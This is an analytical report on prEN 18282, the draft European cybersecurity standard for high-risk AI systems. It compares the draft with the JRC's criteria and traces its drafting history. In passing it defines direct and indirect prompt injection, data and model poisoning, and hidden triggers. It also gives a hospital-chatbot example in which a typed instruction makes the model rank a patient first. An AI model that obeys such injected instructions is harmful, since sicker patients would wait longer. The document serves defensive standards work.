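JTC 21/WG 5 was already planning its cybersecurity standard when the JRC published its criteria in October 2024. The working group's draft, prEN 18282, follows most of the criteria at least in outline, but departs from them on ordinary IT security and possibly on whose losses count as a risk. JRC officials helped review the Act's draft standards in early 2025, but no public document links any clause of prEN 18282 to their comments.

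### From work item to public enquiry

The project began as a preliminary work item, an early entry in a committee's programme. According to Genorma, an online catalogue of standards, the review of that item closed on 4 March 2024. Germany's standards body, DIN, has two records of the full project, with start dates of 2 October and 5 November 2024.

In June 2025, WG 5 was working through comments on a draft and expected the public enquiry to open in July, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN's project record gives 27 August 2025 as the due date for that step, which WG 5 missed by more than eight months.

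By December 2025 the Commission had reviewed the working draft and listed improvements the draft needed before it could give a presumption of conformity. ETUC reported that the drafting team was carrying out a "comprehensive redrafting exercise" in response. The team hoped to finish a new version before Christmas and settle the comments on it by the end of January. At a JTC 21 meeting in November, the Commission had promised to assess each standard it had requested before the enquiry on that standard opened. The Commission blamed the committee's delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

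The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026, and national standards bodies collected the comments. Serbia's record gives 6 July as the enquiry's closing date, while DIN accepted comments until 15 July.

CEN's record lists 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. A European standard normally needs a formal vote after the enquiry, but CEN and CENELEC's exceptional measures of 2025 allow direct publication after a positive enquiry vote, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. The target was the last quarter of 2026. In late October, a CEN-CENELEC (2026) news item described the AI Act standards as in the "final stretch" before publication.

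As of early December 2026, the public records show no enquiry result, revised draft or Commission assessment of the May text. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists prEN 18282 as still under development. If CEN keeps to its forecast, it will publish the standard about seven weeks before the Commission's request expires. Even then, providers could not rely on it until the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

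### How the draft works

National standards bodies sell the draft. The free sample contains the contents list, the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions, but only the headings of the binding clauses.

Those headings set out the work in a fixed order. The provider first determines the system's circumstances, including its operating context and the assets that need protection. It then identifies AI-specific vulnerabilities and the threats that could exploit them, decides which risks are relevant, and selects and tests measures. It documents each stage, and a separate heading covers the instructions for users.

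For the hospital chatbot described earlier, the circumstances would include the public website and the connection to medical records. The vulnerability is that the model can't reliably distinguish instructions from symptoms. The threat is a patient who types an instruction to be ranked first, and the risk is that someone sicker waits longer.

The clause on measures is the longest, at about twelve pages. It covers each of the five threats in Article 15(5) under the same five headings, which also come from the Act: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The draft defines detection as identifying attacks or attempted attacks, and control as limiting, containing or managing their consequences over time. The examples in this table are invented.

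| Threat | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Accept data only from known sources | Look for odd patterns in new data | Pause retraining | Remove the bad data and retrain | Have staff review outputs |
| Model poisoning | Check where a pre-trained model came from | Test it for hidden triggers | Take it out of use | Install a clean model | Restrict what the model can access |
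| Adversarial examples | Train the model on manipulated inputs | Flag unusual inputs | Send them to a person | Retrain on the attacks found | Limit what one output can trigger |
| Confidentiality attacks | Give less detailed outputs | Watch for mass queries | Block the account | Retrain without the exposed data | Cap queries per user |
| Model flaws | Review the design before training | Test for known weaknesses | Switch off the affected function | Correct the flaw and retest | Use fixed rules in dangerous cases |

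A further heading covers threats to generative AI. The definitions include prompt injection, which Article 15(5) does not name. They distinguish direct injection, in which the attacker types instructions into the system, from indirect injection, in which the attacker hides them in a document or web page that the system later reads. The definition of data poisoning is also wider than the Act's, because it includes tampering with data that a system looks up while in use.

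The public text does not make clear whether the duty covers attacks by a dishonest employee. WG 5 repeats the Act's phrase about unauthorised third parties in the draft's introduction, but its definition of data poisoning applies to any attacker.

The testing clause has headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and the exploitation of models or algorithms. It also covers combined tests and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Another heading, "Life cycle triggers", suggests that certain events, perhaps retraining, require new tests.

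### The draft against the eleven criteria

In the table below, the results for criteria 4, 5, 7 and 10 are based on published wording. The others are based wholly or partly on headings and could change when checked against the full clauses.

| JRC criterion | What the draft contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment and mitigation plan | Steps from circumstances to risks, followed by measures | Met in outline |
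| 2. Objectives for the whole system | A heading on required outcomes, but measures arranged by attack | Unclear |
| 3. Verification through testing | A clause on tests, with acceptance criteria | Met in outline |
| 4. AI-specific vulnerabilities | All five threats in Article 15(5) | Met |
| 5. Existing controls for infrastructure | Conventional cybersecurity out of scope | Not met |
| 6. Fit with data and robustness standards | Intended for use with other standards; guidance in an annex | Unclear |
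| 7. Risks to people | Named in the introduction, but one note refers to harm to an organisation | Mixed |
| 8. Focus on the product throughout its life | Covers the life cycle; an annex recommends organisational controls | Largely met |
| 9. Verifiable requirements | Objective criteria promised in the scope | Unclear |
| 10. All sectors and types of system | Covers high-risk systems in general | Met |
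| 11. Modern AI | Prompt injection defined; about a page on generative AI | Partly met |

prEN 18282 follows the JRC most closely on risk assessment. Like the JRC, WG 5 places the assessment inside the provider's overall risk management instead of creating a second system. JTC 21 is writing a companion standard for that overall process, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which it also sent to enquiry in May.

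It is less certain that prEN 18282 follows the JRC's criteria on testing. The draft has a heading for acceptance criteria, which is a good sign because the JRC wanted providers to verify that they had met their security objectives. But that heading shares a page with four others, so the text under it can hardly include a pass mark for every kind of attack. The standard probably lets providers set their own limits, in which case the tests would be only as useful as its restrictions on that choice allow.

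WG 5 arranged the measures by attack, while the JRC wanted objectives set mainly for the whole system. This arrangement makes it easy to check that the standard covers everything Article 15(5) lists, but a provider could work through all five threats without asking whether the complete product is safe. The control measures reduce this problem, because limiting the consequences of an attack usually involves parts of the system outside the model. The combined tests may also help, and the text under the heading "Required outcomes" could contain the kind of objectives the JRC wanted.

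### Conventional cybersecurity

The draft departs most clearly from the JRC's criteria in its treatment of the servers, networks and ordinary software around the model. The JRC recommended using existing controls for them. In the introduction to the draft, WG 5 acknowledges that an AI system's security depends on this infrastructure, but places conventional cybersecurity outside the document's scope. An annex recommends including AI in the provider's information security management, but the annex is informative, so providers need not follow it.

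WG 5 explains that existing ICT standards and established practices typically cover these matters, and that providers should use prEN 18282 alongside the other harmonised standards for the AI Act. The first reason is sound for security, because a company that already protects its servers well gains little from reading the same rules again in an AI standard.

The legal difficulty is harder to dismiss. Article 15(5) covers the whole system, and the Commission's request lists cybersecurity as a single subject, so no other AI Act standard is meant to cover stolen passwords or unpatched servers. A provider might have to prove that part of its compliance separately, for example through the Cyber Resilience Act.

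The Commission doesn't allow a standard to cover a legal requirement merely by referring to another standard. This rule may have contributed to the exclusion, although WG 5 doesn't mention it. The draft has no normative references, so it makes no other standard binding. WG 5 could still have written the necessary infrastructure controls into the draft itself.

The exclusion of conventional cybersecurity might not be final. It appears in the introduction but not in the scope clause, which refers broadly to the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. One of the DIN records has a different scope text that explicitly excludes conventional cybersecurity. Annex ZA, the draft's version of Annex Z, should show the parts of Article 15(5) that WG 5 intends to cover.

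### Harm to an organisation

The draft defines a cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident, weighted by the incident's probability. A note from EN ISO/IEC 27000 adds that such a risk is associated with threats that could "cause harm to an organization".

The JRC had warned about this tendency in international standards. If the hospital chatbot's provider rated an attack by its own losses, it might score a delayed diagnosis lower than a day's outage of the booking system.

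However, the draft's introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a separate definition of "risk" follows the AI Act, so the note may be left over from the older standard. The note would still matter if the clause on determining risks used the narrower term, and WG 5 could avoid the problem by deleting one sentence.

The European Commission has already objected to a similar difference in another standard. It told the European Ombudsman's inquiry into the standards process that it had found ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because "risk" means something different in the standard than in the Act.

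### Systems that may be unable to comply

The introduction contains four principles of its own. The third allows a provider to use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in the technical documentation. The fourth is that no one can eliminate every cybersecurity risk.

This resembles the part of the JRC's fourth principle that allows providers to compensate for a weak model elsewhere in the system. But the public text of the draft contains no warning like the JRC's that some high-risk systems may still be unable to comply.

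The omission could matter. If the hospital wanted the chatbot to allocate appointments without a nurse's review, the provider could show that no mature technique stops prompt injection, add a filter that catches some attacks, and document its reasons. In the JRC's view, the provider would still have to ask whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and redesign the product if it wasn't.

The draft may well require the same. It aims for an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and its clause on risks has a heading for risk acceptance. If the text under that heading obliges providers to reject systems whose remaining risk is too high, the draft would keep the substance of the JRC's warning. If it only asks them to record their reasons for accepting the risk, providers could use the third principle as an easy way to avoid the cybersecurity requirement.

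### Evidence of influence

The Commission's influence on the draft is well documented. WG 5 rewrote its text after the Commission's review, and had good reason to, since the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* made publication of the remaining standards depend on a positive assessment from the Commission.

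The Commission has described its role in different ways. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it did not interfere in how CEN and CENELEC work and could only review standards once they were drafted. In its reply to the Ombudsman, which she dates to February 2026, it described a "central role" before, during and after drafting. Its officials attend meetings, explain the law and review drafts, but do not write the standards.

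That reply also contains the best evidence of the JRC's involvement. DG CONNECT had worked with the JRC to monitor JTC 21, and some JRC staff have access to the committee's files. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from DG CONNECT and the JRC reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. They found problems with the standards' structure and scope, the level of detail in their requirements, and how they fitted together.

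The JRC's 2024 brief raises similar concerns, but that doesn't show that it influenced the review. The officials used a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed for harmonised standards. Under this checklist, standards should have clear wording, reproducible tests, and requirements that apply to the product rather than the company's competence or resources. WG 5 could have met the JRC's criteria on verifiability and product focus by following the checklist alone.

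The reply also does not identify the problems the officials found in the cybersecurity draft. ETUC attributes the later review to the Commission, without mentioning the JRC or listing the improvements.

The scope in the preliminary work item already used the Act's wording almost unchanged, including the list of attacks and the five kinds of measure. By May 2026, WG 5 had added organisational solutions, the system's life cycle and objective criteria for choosing solutions. All three additions fit the JRC's advice, but they also have sources in the Act or the Commission's requests. In its 2023 request, the Commission asked for organisational as well as technical solutions, and Article 15(1) requires cybersecurity throughout the life cycle.

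The Commission adopted its first request in May 2023, four months before the JRC published its principles, so the published report cannot have shaped that request. But DG CONNECT staff co-wrote the report, so ideas may have passed between the two departments in either direction. The JRC's 2024 brief cited the report to support setting objectives for the whole system. By then, the JRC's advice and the Commission's expectations were hard to separate.

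Other influences are easier to trace. WG 5 adapted its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, and took other definitions from the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and older ISO standards. None of the published definitions cites a JRC report. In June 2025, ETUC named ETSI and JTC 13, another CEN-CENELEC committee, among the groups WG 5 worked with on cybersecurity.

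prEN 18282 excludes conventional cybersecurity, whereas the JRC's brief includes infrastructure controls in the standard. This is further evidence that WG 5 did not use the brief as a template. The JRC more likely influenced the draft indirectly, by helping the Commission decide what to expect and by commenting on earlier versions.

Minutes of WG 5's meetings might show whether any of those comments changed the text, but they are not public. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman treated this lack of access as a significant issue. The inquiry ended on 25 November with *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), in which the Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving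 them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.
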